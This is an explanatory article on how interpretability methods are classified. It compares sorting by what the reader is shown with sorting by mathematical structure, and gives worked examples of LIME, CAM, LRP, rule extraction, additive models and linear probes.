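# Classifying interpretability methods: by what the reader is shown and by mathematical structure

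## What is being sorted when interpretability methods are classified

An interpretability method is a procedure that produces information meant to help people understand what a machine-learning model does. One method colours the parts of a scan that counted towards a diagnosis. Another prints a rule or a sentence, and a third returns a set of vectors that mean little to anyone who doesn't know the relevant mathematics. Some authors call the same procedures explainability methods, and the field is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). The vocabulary has never been standardised, and *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) devotes an appendix to the differing definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability" in the literature.

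Researchers publish several hundred papers a year on interpretability, and many have tried to classify its methods. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, knew of six papers from 2021 alone that did so. These classifications often disagree, partly because they sort different things. Tjoa and Guan (2021), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divide methods into those whose output people can take in directly and those whose output they must first understand mathematically. Readers need a few terms to see what this classification and its rivals each sort.

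### Models, activations and gradients

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the model's outputs fit example data. The trained model turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as the probability that the patient has flu.

Many of the methods discussed here apply to neural networks, which compute in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and the activations of a whole layer form a list. For example, a neuron might receive a 1 for a patient's headache and a 1 for their sneezing. It multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1, subtracts 1 from the total, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its activation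 for this patient is 2. For a patient who only sneezes, it is 0. If the next layer multiplies the activation by 0.3, the first patient's flu score rises by 0.6.

Anyone can follow that arithmetic, but a single prediction by a real network can involve millions of such multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. No human can trace that many steps from input to output.

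The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. In the example, the rate is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for headache and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for sneezing. Training uses gradients that describe how the model's error responds to its weights, while interpretability methods mostly use gradients that describe how the output responds to the input. A gradient holds only near the input where it is computed. For a patient with neither symptom, the neuron's sum is −1 and stays below zero after a slight change, so both rates are zero.

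### Calculation, values and display

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates its method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), with a doctor who receives a flu prediction and the symptoms that led to it. Tjoa and Guan borrow the example. The numbers and calculation that follow are invented, and the calculation is simpler than LIME's.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of flu based on four entries in the record. Someone deletes one entry at a time, reruns the model and subtracts the new output from 0.80.

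| Entry deleted | New output | Importance of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| headache | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| sneeze | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| weight | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| no fatigue | 0.95 | −0.15 |

The deleting and subtracting is the calculation. The right-hand column holds the values it returns, which researchers call an attribution. How a doctor will see those values is still open. A designer could draw a bar chart:

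```
headache     ████████   +0.40
sneeze       ██████     +0.30
weight       ░          −0.05
no fatigue   ░░░        −0.15
```

The same values could become highlighting in the record itself, here with bold for entries that favour flu and italics for entries that count against it:

> **headache**, **sneeze**, *weight*, *no fatigue*

Or a program could turn them into a sentence: "The model predicted flu mainly because of the headache and the sneezing, although the patient reported no fatigue."

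All three displays come from the same calculation and the same list, but they carry different information. The chart shows everything in the list. The highlighting shows the direction of each entry's effect but not its size. The sentence leaves out weight, and its word "because" makes a causal claim that a reader may take further than four subtractions justify.

Something similar happened to the original figure. The caption by Ribeiro and colleagues lists headache and sneeze as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, but doesn't mention weight. Tjoa and Guan's version lists weight as a second factor against flu. LIME also limits the number of entries in an explanation, so an entry can be dropped before any figure is drawn.

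Ribeiro and colleagues also show the same real numbers in two displays. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, they drew the importance of the main words as a bar chart and coloured the same words in the text. Both displays show that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

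Changing the calculation while keeping the display is harder to notice. LIME generates many versions of the record with random entries missing, rather than deleting entries one at a time. It runs the model on each version and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, with versions close to the original record counting for more. The weights in that sum are the importance values. For example, a model might output 1 if a patient has a headache or sneezes, and 0 otherwise. If a patient does both, deleting either symptom leaves the output at 1, so one-at-a-time deletion gives each an importance of 0. Fitting a weighted sum plus a constant to all four combinations of the two symptoms, each counted equally, gives each an importance of 0.5. Either list would make an ordinary bar chart, and a doctor looking at the chart could not tell which calculation produced it.

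Speith makes nearly the same distinctions, separating a method's functioning, its result and its output format. His "result" covers more than a list of values, because some methods return example cases or a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. He observes that the output format does not depend on the other two. This is right for labelling methods, though in practice some values suit only one medium. Molnar gives the example of partial dependence, the average prediction as one feature varies, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of his textbook. It is informative as a curve, but he considers a table of the coordinates the wrong choice.

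### The three common distinctions

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found only three distinctions common to all of them. These distinctions remain standard. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which deals with clinical decision support, uses them as its main criteria, and *Transparent AI* (2025) covers them for policy readers. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) adds a fourth, between methods tied to one kind of data and methods that work on several.

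**Built-in or post hoc.** Interpretability is built in when the developer chooses a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. A post hoc method is applied to a model after training. Other names for built-in interpretability are intrinsic, inherent and ante hoc. "Transparent" is also common, but Speith dislikes the term because someone who can see every weight of a deep network may still understand almost nothing. Molnar points out that size matters too, since nobody can take in a regression with hundreds of features as a whole, even though each coefficient remains readable.

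He also shows how small the difference between the two categories can be. In a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the patient's value for that feature and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley values. These divide a prediction among its features, and textbooks normally classify them as a post hoc method.

**Local or global.** *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) defines a local explanation as one for a single prediction and a global explanation as one that describes the entire model's behaviour. The flu list is local, and sneezing might count for little for the next patient. A global counterpart would shuffle the "sneeze" column across all patients and measure how much the model's error grows. The two can differ because a feature that matters on average may be irrelevant to a given case. The distinction also applies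 to built-in interpretability. A very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole, while one patient's path through it is easy to trace.

**Model-specific or model-agnostic.** A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the deletion procedure above would work on any model that tolerates missing entries. A model-specific method depends on the internals of a particular kind of model. For example, a method that reads a neuron's activations doesn't work on a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees and has no neurons. According to *Transparent AI*, model-specific techniques are generally more precise. Molnar favors model-agnostic methods for their flexibility, because a team can replace its model and keep the same kind of explanation. Speith treats this distinction as a subdivision of post hoc methods.

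Under these labels, the flu list is post hoc, local and model-agnostic, whether it is shown as a chart, as highlighted words or as a sentence. The three distinctions describe how a method gets information from the model and how much of the model it covers. They do not describe the display, so a clinician cannot use them to judge whether she will be able to read the output.

### Tjoa and Guan's two halves

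Erico Tjoa and Cuntai Guan say they designed the categories in their survey, subtitled "Toward Medical XAI", especially to give clinicians and practitioners a perspective on the available methods. The survey came out as a preprint in 2019, went online in its journal version in October 2020, and appeared in the November 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. Tjoa and Guan worried that people would favour whatever is easy to read over whatever demands mathematics, without a medical reason for the preference. They also hoped to encourage more mathematical training in medicine. However, they concede that the survey's formulas make it better suited to technically oriented readers.

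The survey counts research as interpretability work if it attempts to explain a model's decisions, uncover patterns in its inner mechanism, or present the system through coherent models or mathematics. It includes even loose attempts to make algorithms more credible. The survey first sets out the categories and then applies them to medical research.

The first half of the scheme, perceptive interpretability, covers saliency, signal and verbal methods, whose output a person can perceive and will often find "obvious". The second half, interpretability via mathematical structure, covers predefined models, feature extraction, sensitivity and optimization.

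Tjoa and Guan's overview figure shows how the perceptive and mathematical categories relate. Perceptive outputs lead directly to the "interpretability interface", the boundary between information a person can interpret and the thinking needed to understand it. Mathematical outputs must first pass through one more layer of cognitive processing.

Neither kind of method is better than the other. A program that labels a picture "cat" can show the patch containing the cat. Tjoa and Guan argue that this leaves the model as much of a black box as before, even though most people will accept the patch as an explanation, and that the model may have used objects in the background. When such visual evidence is wrong, it may also give no clue about how to repair the model. The drawback of mathematical analysis is that its patterns often have many dimensions, and reducing them to something a person can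 see may discard important detail.

The extra layer in the figure is a claim about people, and the survey offers little evidence for it. Tjoa and Guan find a similar lack of evidence in the literature they review. Their tables record whether researchers tested each method on human subjects, and they remark that many papers simply assume interpretability, though they don't think this is always wrong. The number of extra steps also depends on the reader. A statistician may need none to understand a regression coefficient, while a patient may need several to understand a heat map. Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read small Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, while laypeople may prefer a short list of weighted features. They add that no user could be expected to follow a list of hundreds of features.

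The design is also odd because the first half groups methods mostly by what the reader is shown, while categories in the second half such as sensitivity and optimization refer to how the explanation is calculated. A method can therefore belong to both halves, as LIME does.

Tjoa and Guan's scheme thus contains two of the four views compared here: sorting by what the reader is shown and sorting by mathematical structure. The third view, which Speith proposes, gives each method several labels, one for each independent property. The fourth starts from the user's question. Arya and colleagues at IBM Research observe that a doctor may want to see similar patients with the same diagnosis, while a rejected loan applicant wants the main reasons for the decision and a way to reverse it. A regulator needs to know how the whole system behaves, and a developer wants to know where the model is less confident.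 The team arranges methods in a small decision tree of such questions, which guides the choice of method.

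## Sorting by what the reader is shown

Sorting methods by what the reader is shown makes it easier to choose one the reader can understand. A hospital installing a diagnostic model, for example, usually knows more about its staff than about interpretability research. Its radiologists read images and its nurses work from written protocols, but few of them know what a gradient is. Even a correct explanation is useless to staff who can't read it, and the hospital can change the method more easily than the staff. A catalogue arranged this way lets it rule out unsuitable methods early.

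Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, argue for sorting the whole literature by what the reader is shown. They write that developers want explanations that accurately reflect a model's logic, which rules express in a compact and structured way. Lay users prefer an explanation that builds a "story" about which inputs counted most. Numbers are also compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand. Vilone and Longo take the contrast between developers and lay users from a 1989 conference paper, which predates nearly every method in their catalogue.

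The perceptive half of Tjoa and Guan's scheme rests on a similar idea, with saliency, signal and verbal methods as its three categories.

### Saliency: values attached to an input

Tjoa and Guan define a saliency method as one that explains a decision by giving each component of the input a value for its contribution. They write the value for component xᵢ as v(xᵢ), and a large magnitude typically means that the component was a significant reason for the prediction.

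The definition does not restrict v, so it covers the flu list from the previous section, scores attached to the words of a review, and the coloured areas on a scan. A saliency method therefore doesn't have to produce a picture, although most of the well-known ones do. Researchers have also used very different calculations to determine what counts as a "significant reason".

Many of these calculations apply to convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, which are high where the image matches the filter's pattern.

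**Class activation mapping (CAM)** turns these grids into a heat map. It was originally a method for networks that average each feature map in the last convolutional layer and then compute the score for a class as a weighted sum of those averages. CAM applies the same weights to the individual positions, before any averaging:

```
M_c(x, y) = Σ_k  w_k^c · f_k(x, y)
```

Here f_k(x, y) is the activation of filter k at position (x, y), and w_k^c is the weight of that filter in the score for class c.

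An invented example network has two filters, one for pointed ears and one for dog leads, and its feature maps have only four positions. The cat score weights the ear filter by 2 and the lead filter by −1. The dog score weights them by 0 and 1.

| Position | Ear filter | Lead filter | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| top right | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
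| bottom right | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| **average** | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The averages of the two maps are the class scores, so the network predicts "cat" by 2 to 1. Each map is an exact breakdown of its score by position, but a coarse one, because each position in the last layer draws on a large patch of the image. Software stretches the small grid over the full image, which makes the map look more detailed than it is.

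**Grad-CAM** generalises CAM to networks that don't end in an average and a weighted sum. It replaces CAM's fixed weights with averaged gradients. For each feature map, it computes how fast the class score changes with the activation at each position, and uses the average of those rates as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative totals to zero.

In the example, each position supplies a quarter of the average, so the cat score changes at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5 with every cell of the ear map and −1/4 = −0.25 with every cell of the lead map. The four positions get 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the −1 becomes 0. The result is the CAM map on a different scale, without the evidence against "cat".

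Vilone and Longo explain that Grad-CAM reads the last convolutional layer because the fully connected layers after it no longer preserve where things are in the image, and the layers before it detect simpler patterns. One medical use that Tjoa and Guan list comes from the developers of CheXpert, a large collection of chest radiographs, who used Grad-CAM to show where a model had found pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs.

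**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts at the output and works back to individual pixels. The relevance of the output neuron is simply its score. That neuron divides its relevance among the neurons feeding it, in proportion to their contributions. Each of those neurons does the same with its own share, and the process continues until all the relevance has reached the input. The values in every layer add up to the output score. Tjoa and Guan give this rule for a single step:

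```
R_i(l) = Σ_j  [ a_i · w_ij⁺ / Σ_i (a_i · w_ij⁺) ] · R_j(l+1)
```

R_i(l) is the relevance of neuron i in layer l, and a_i is its activation. The plus sign means that the weight from neuron i to neuron j counts only if it is positive.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 1 and 2. One hidden neuron adds them and gets 3. Another multiplies the first pixel by 3, subtracts the second and gets 1. The output is twice the "adding" neuron plus four times the "subtracting" neuron, or 6 + 4 = 10. LRP proceeds as follows:

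1. The output starts with a relevance of 10. It passes 6 to the adding neuron and 4 to the subtracting neuron.
2. The adding neuron received 1 from the first pixel and 2 from the second, so it passes them 2 and 4.
3. The subtracting neuron had a positive contribution only from the first pixel, which receives all 4.
4. The first pixel ends with 2 + 4 = 6 and the second with 4. The total is still 10.

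*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) gives another version of the rule that keeps negative contributions. Under that version, the subtracting neuron divides its relevance of 4 in the ratio 3 to −2, so the first pixel gets 12 from that neuron and the second gets −8.

| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weights only | 6 | 4 | 10 |
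| Positive and negative weights | 14 | −4 | 10 |

Both rules are called LRP, conserve relevance, and produce a heat map. The first rule's map would show both pixels supporting the prediction, while the second's would show one supporting it and one opposing it. Setting the second pixel to zero raises the output from 10 to 14, which agrees with the second rule's −4.

Tjoa and Guan object to the category because of formulas like these. They call CAM and LRP heuristic because both rest on the assumption that some prescribed combination of weights and activations will eventually yield something interpretable. The intermediate steps are hard to scrutinise, and changing a single weight reveals little. They want stronger evidence than a heat map that lands on the right object.

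They also doubt that developers know what medical readers need. A heat map may highlight a lesion that a radiologist can already see, when she might instead want to know why a haemorrhage is epidural (outside the tough membrane around the brain) rather than subdural (beneath it). This is a problem for the case that opened this section, because a hospital may know that its radiologists read pictures but not know which picture would answer their question.

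### Signal: pictures made from activations

Tjoa and Guan use "signal method" for methods that observe the stimulation of neurons. The simplest is to look at a feature map directly. It often resembles a very blurred picture, close to zero everywhere except for a patch where the filter has detected something. The patches correspond to lines and curves in the first layers of a network and to complex things such as faces and keyboards in deeper layers. Raw feature maps may be too distorted to read, so researchers have developed several ways to turn activations into clearer images.

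**DeconvNet** runs a network approximately backwards, from the last layer to the first, to reconstruct something like the original image. The inversion can't be exact because networks discard information. For example, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each small block, so a block containing 1, 5, 2 and 0 becomes a single 5. Tjoa and Guan report that the reconstruction still looks like a slightly blurred version of the original. Readers can also see what a layer responded to most strongly. In the version that Vilone and Longo describe, DeconvNet projects a layer's nine highest activations back onto the image and masks the rest.

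**Guided backpropagation** modifies the ordinary gradient, which a program computes by passing numbers back through the network from the output to the input. The method replaces negative numbers with zero on the way.

The two-pixel network illustrates this if the output now subtracts four times the subtracting neuron's value instead of adding it. The ordinary gradient for the first pixel is 2 × 1 − 4 × 3 = −10, so a slightly brighter pixel would lower the output. Guided backpropagation blocks the −4 at the subtracting neuron and returns 2 × 1 = 2. The sign flips because the method follows only the path that raises the output and ignores the stronger effect of the path that lowers it. According to Vilone and Longo, this restriction produces sharper images.

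**Activation maximisation** doesn't need an image from the user. It holds the network's weights fixed and searches for an input that makes a chosen neuron, or group of neurons, as active as possible:

```
x* = argmax over x of ‖a(x)‖
```

Here a(x) is the list of activations of the chosen neurons, and the double bars stand for some measure of their combined strength. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the program computes the gradient of this combined strength with respect to every pixel and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the strength.

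One step can be worked through with the flu neuron from the previous section, whose activation is twice the headache value plus the sneezing value, minus 1. If both inputs start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. The gradient is 2 for headache and 1 for sneezing, so a step of 0.1 moves the inputs to 0.7 and 0.6 and the activation to 1.0. Further steps would raise the activation without limit, so researchers restrict the inputs or add a penalty for implausible ones, which they call regularisation.

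With a large image network, the result can be a surreal mixture of swirling patterns and parts of dog faces. Tjoa and Guan point to an interactive collection of such images for GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier. These images also become more complex from the shallow layers to the deep ones.

They object to signal methods by asking what anyone should do with a reconstructed image or a dog-like swirl, and how it helps to pin down the role of a group of neurons. They also note that optimisation problems with many parameters rarely have a single solution, so a minor alteration might produce a different strange image. Even the flu neuron has this problem, since a headache value of 1 without sneezing and a sneezing value of 2 without a headache both give an activation of 1.

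Tjoa and Guan class these methods as perceptive. Their table records human studies for Grad-CAM, LIME and rule sets, but not for any of the signal methods it lists. A reader can easily recognise a dog face but still has to work out what it implies about the network.

### Where the word "signal" came from

Tjoa and Guan cite Kindermans and colleagues for the term, but the cited paper uses it differently. Kindermans and colleagues divide *saliency methods* into three groups:

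- Gradient methods show how a small change to the input affects the score.
- Signal methods try to isolate the input patterns that stimulate neurons in higher layers. DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and PatternNet are the examples.
- Attribution methods divide the output among the inputs, and the shares must add up to approximately the original output. This requirement is called completeness.

Kindermans and colleagues treat signal methods as a kind of saliency method, whereas Tjoa and Guan make them a separate category. Guided backpropagation therefore falls outside Tjoa and Guan's saliency category. They discuss PatternNet under saliency because it produces saliency maps, although Kindermans and colleagues name it as a signal method. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that the inversion methods in their signal category also use saliency maps to display their results.

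The older grouping fits this view of classification better. Guided backpropagation and LRP both give a value to every pixel of the user's image, so a radiologist would see a highlighted scan from either. Kindermans and colleagues drew the distinction so that they could test each group's reliability separately.

Activation maximisation is a better reason for a separate category, though it isn't among their signal methods. It creates a new image that doesn't come from any patient. A scheme based strictly on what people see could therefore separate markings on an existing input from newly created images. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation would then mostly be grouped with saliency methods.

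Other writers define these terms in still other ways. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which reviews evidence that many heat maps reveal little about the model, uses "saliency" and "feature attribution" interchangeably. Kindermans and colleagues reserve "attribution" for methods that aim at completeness. A buyer who asks two vendors for an attribution method could therefore get different kinds of calculation, even if both vendors follow published usage.

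### Verbal: rules and extracted phrases

Tjoa and Guan describe verbal interpretability as coming in chunks of language that people can grasp naturally. Their main examples are logical rules of the form "if A, then B" and passages of text.

A rule set is a collection of such rules. Tjoa and Guan quote one line from a study of how people read them: "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". In logical notation, the line is:

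```
(rainy ∧ grumpy) ∨ calm  →  dairy ∨ vegetables
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". If it is rainy and someone is grumpy, or if someone is calm, the rule recommends dairy or vegetables. Each side of the rule is in disjunctive normal form, which means it lists alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative may combine several conditions with "and".

Plain words can be easier to read than symbols but more ambiguous. A reader might take the English version, "rainy and grumpy or calm", to require rain in both cases, and the notation removes that ambiguity.

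The rules a reader sees may be the model itself, or a program may have extracted them from another kind of model. For neural networks, Vilone and Longo distinguish "decompositional" extraction, which derives rules from the weights of individual neurons, from "pedagogical" extraction, which ignores the weights and finds rules that imitate the network's outputs. "Eclectic" methods combine the two.

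One example comes from a linear classifier for tumours. The extracted rule classifies a mass as benign if cell size is at most 3, the bare-nuclei score is at most 1 and the normal-nucleoli score is at most 7. Geometrically, the rule describes a box inside the region that the classifier labels benign. The extraction algorithm can maximise either the box's volume or the number of patients it contains. These goals may lead to different rules for the same classifier, and a doctor who sees only the rule can't tell which goal produced it.

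To choose a rule set, MUSE (model understanding through subspace explanations) explicitly trades off how closely the rules imitate the original model, how short the set is and how much the rules contradict one another.

A verbal explanation of a text classifier's output can also be an excerpt from the input. The *encoder–generator framework* that Tjoa and Guan describe extracts part of a review to justify a model's rating. In their example, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" justifies five stars out of five.

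The method uses a generator and an encoder. The generator reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being selected, based on the words before and after it. The encoder then predicts the rating from the selected words. Vilone and Longo explain that the selection must lead to the same prediction as the full text.

Tjoa and Guan write the selection as a list of ones and zeros, z₁ to z_l, with a 1 for each word the generator keeps. Given the review, the generator selects each word independently, so the probability of a selection is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. If three words have selection probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of keeping the first two and dropping the third is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

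This list of ones and zeros is close to a saliency map. A program could use it to colour the selected words in the review, and Tjoa and Guan classify heat scores over words as saliency. If the program instead printed the same words as a phrase, the explanation would be verbal. Under this view, the category changes with the display, although the calculation may be identical.

Other systems generate new sentences. Vilone and Longo describe an image classifier whose explanation identifies a bird as a Brewer Blackbird and mentions its white eye and long, pointed black beak. The training procedure rewards sentences that are relevant to the image and specific to the class. As Vilone and Longo describe them, neither reward measures whether the classifier relied on the eye or the beak, and someone could write a similar sentence from a field guide without access to the model.

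Tjoa and Guan's objection applies to generated text, which may appear to explain a decision while the mechanism that generates it remains unexplained. If a neural network writes the text, the user has a second black box that is hard to troubleshoot when its output is wrong.

Accurate, readable rules can also mislead when they leave out information the reader needs. Tjoa and Guan cite a model for pneumonia patients that yielded the rule "has asthma → lower risk" of death. The pattern was real, since hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A model that recorded the admission could have supported the chain "asthma → intensive care → lower risk". Without that step, a doctor might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, or that these patients need less care.

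### Five output formats

Vilone and Longo sort a much larger set of methods by output. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". The searches returned several thousand results, but only the first ten pages contained relevant articles. These pages gave them around 170 peer-reviewed publications. They then searched the bibliographies, which added 50 more articles, and continued until no new ones appeared.

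The catalogue excludes tutorials, work that had not passed peer review, and tools for visualisation or feature selection that were not designed as explanations. It also leaves out studies that only applied an existing method, for example to images of cancers, partly to keep the number manageable. It therefore shows what researchers have invented, but not which formats hospitals or banks use most, and it offers only indirect evidence about what their staff can read.

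Each method gets a label for its output format alongside four more familiar ones: scope (local or global), stage (built-in or post hoc), problem type and input data. There are five formats:

- **Numeric** explanations are single values, vectors or tables, such as the contribution of each input.
- **Rules** use "if … then" statements.
- **Textual** explanations are statements in natural language, written or spoken.
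- **Visual** explanations include heat maps, graphs and scatter plots.
- **Mixed** explanations combine formats, such as a heat map with a caption.

Visual explanations dominate the work on neural networks. The table of saliency masks has 28 entries, compared with five in the table of textual explanations. Text is still the oldest format in the collection, though. Vilone and Longo suggest that the first method of any format was probably Mycin, a rule-based expert system from the 1970s that answered users' questions in English.

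They give format its own label because the other labels don't determine it. One of their examples is Feature Tweaking, a method for random forests that returns a number, the size of the change that would move a case into another class. It doesn't return a rule, even though the trees in a random forest are easy to rewrite as rules. A bank that wanted rules and chose this method by the type of model wouldn't get them.

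Vilone and Longo call the format label "brand-new" and say that no published survey had considered it. That is somewhat too strong, because the verbal category in Tjoa and Guan's earlier scheme already groups methods by the medium of their output. But Vilone and Longo apply the idea more consistently, as the following comparison shows.

| Method | Tjoa and Guan | Kindermans and colleagues | Vilone and Longo |
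|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | saliency | saliency (attribution) | visual |
| Grad-CAM | saliency | not discussed | visual |
| Guided backpropagation | signal | saliency (signal) | visual |
| PatternNet | saliency | saliency (signal) | visual |
| Activation maximisation | signal | not discussed | visual |
| Rule sets | verbal | not discussed | rules |
| Phrases from a review | verbal | not discussed | textual |

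The visual format includes both saliency and signal methods, which removes the disputed boundary between them. It also groups a highlighted scan with an image of dog-like swirls. Verbal methods split into rules and text. This distinction is useful for someone who has to check whether an explanation applies to the next case, because a rule, unlike an extracted phrase, states the conditions under which it applies.

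The two schemes differ most on pictures that require training to read. t-SNE, for example, plots the activations of a network's inner layers in two dimensions so that similar inputs appear close together. Vilone and Longo classify such plots as visual, but Tjoa and Guan put t-SNE in the mathematical half of their scheme because a reader must know something about the procedure to interpret the clusters. A clinician may see the dots without knowing what the distance between them means. A hospital choosing a display therefore could not rely on the label "visual" to predict whether its staff will understand it.

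The numeric format has a different weakness, which is that the label depends on how researchers usually present a method, and a programmer can easily change that. Vilone and Longo's examples of numeric methods produce values that, they say, developers can present as bar plots or surface charts. LRP also computes a list of numbers, but they classify it as visual because its users normally see a heat map. Rules have less of this problem, since turning a list of importance values into a valid rule requires a new calculation.

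### Content instead of medium

McDermid and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting methods by what they produce: feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. These categories describe an explanation's content, whatever its medium, so the flu list would still be feature importance if it were drawn as a bar chart.

The two approaches can group methods very differently, as in Vilone and Longo's catalogue, where surrogate models appear under several formats. *Distill-and-Compare* fits an additive model to the outputs of a larger model and reports each feature's contribution, so it is listed as numeric. TREPAN fits a decision tree to a neural network and is listed under rules. Another system fits a decision tree alongside a random forest and describes the tree's logic in sentences, so it is listed as textual. LIME also fits a simple model, but it is listed under mixed explanations.

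Sorting by format works less well for examples. Some methods explain a model by selecting typical cases from its training data, known as prototypes, or cases that the model handles badly. Vilone and Longo place many of these methods under mixed explanations because the format depends on the data. An example from a collection of photographs is a photograph, and an example from a set of patient records is a record. A doctor who wants to see similar patients would have to search the mixed category, which also includes captioned heat maps and interactive dashboards. She could find the examples directly using McDermid and colleagues' categories, but she would still have to check whether each method displays them in a form she can use.

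## Sorting by mathematical structure

A doctor may find an explanation easy to read but still be unable to check it or correct the model behind it. A heat map doesn't show the rule that produced it. The two versions of LRP in the previous section gave the same pixel opposite signs, and someone who knows the formulas can see why. The main argument for sorting methods by their mathematics is that a formula makes its assumptions explicit, so people can examine them and sometimes change them.

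The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, for example, was an additive model trained on data from 14,199 patients (*Interpretable machine learning*, 2019). Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and this one also had terms for some pairs of features. Asthma therefore had its own term, and *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that an expert can fix the error by setting that term to zero.

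The model adds its contributions on a log-odds scale and then converts the total into a probability. As an invented example, suppose it starts at −3 for every patient, adds 1.5 for one patient's age and subtracts 0.5 for asthma. The total of −2 corresponds to a 12% risk of death. The edit sets the asthma term to zero, which raises the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that a research team including a physician made this edit to the pneumonia model. The team called the edit conservative because asthma should arguably raise the risk. Another repair is to add the missing record of intensive care and retrain the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk.

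Other kinds of model can learn the same errors without making them visible. *GAM Changer* (2021), which presents the editing software, shows that an additive model trained on the same data gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. A random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, learned the same pattern, but it was harder to detect because neither has a single curve for age. The additive model's curve shows only what the model learned, so finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis.

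### Pre-defined models

In the first of Tjoa and Guan's four mathematical categories, the modeler chooses the model's form in advance, based on a hypothesis about the system, and uses the data only to fit the parameters. The model's terms are interpretable because the hypothesis gives them a meaning.

The simplest case is a linear model, y = Σ aᵢxᵢ, where aᵢ is the contribution of one unit of xᵢ. Tjoa and Guan consider it highly interpretable if it performs well. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

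```
g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)
```

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and g is the link function, which sets the scale on which the contributions add up, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Each f is a curve for one feature, so a reader can plot and inspect the curves one at a time. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) plots the curve for a measure of blood oxygenation in a model of deaths in intensive care. The plotted risk is high when the measure is low, as a doctor would expect.

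Additive models can also include terms for interactions between features. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which examines a lung-cancer risk model, defines an additive model of order n as one with a term for every group of up to n features. With 50 features, a model of order 1 has 50 curves. Order 2 adds 1,225 terms for pairs, and order 3 adds another 19,600 for triples. The order-3 model is still additive, but it has too many terms for anyone to read.

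The analyst doesn't have to fix the whole equation beforehand. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compares three ways to predict daily hospital visits for asthma: a generalised linear model, a neural network and a method that builds a short equation from a library of candidate functions. The third is meant as a middle ground between a readable model and a flexible one.

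**Linear probes** apply a simple model to the inside of a complicated one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the activations h of one layer and train a linear classifier to predict the correct label from them:

```
probe(h) = softmax(W·h + b)
```

W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers placed at different points.

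Alain and Bengio tested probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw image got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error fell to 76% about halfway through the network and to 31% at the last layer they probed. The network can't add information about the image, so the later layers must be putting the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. To illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable, they compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as computer code. Someone who saw the photograph could escape in time, but someone who saw the printout could not, even though the printout contains more information.

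A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that it learned to extract it. Alain and Bengio also put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Probe results from a trained network therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained one.

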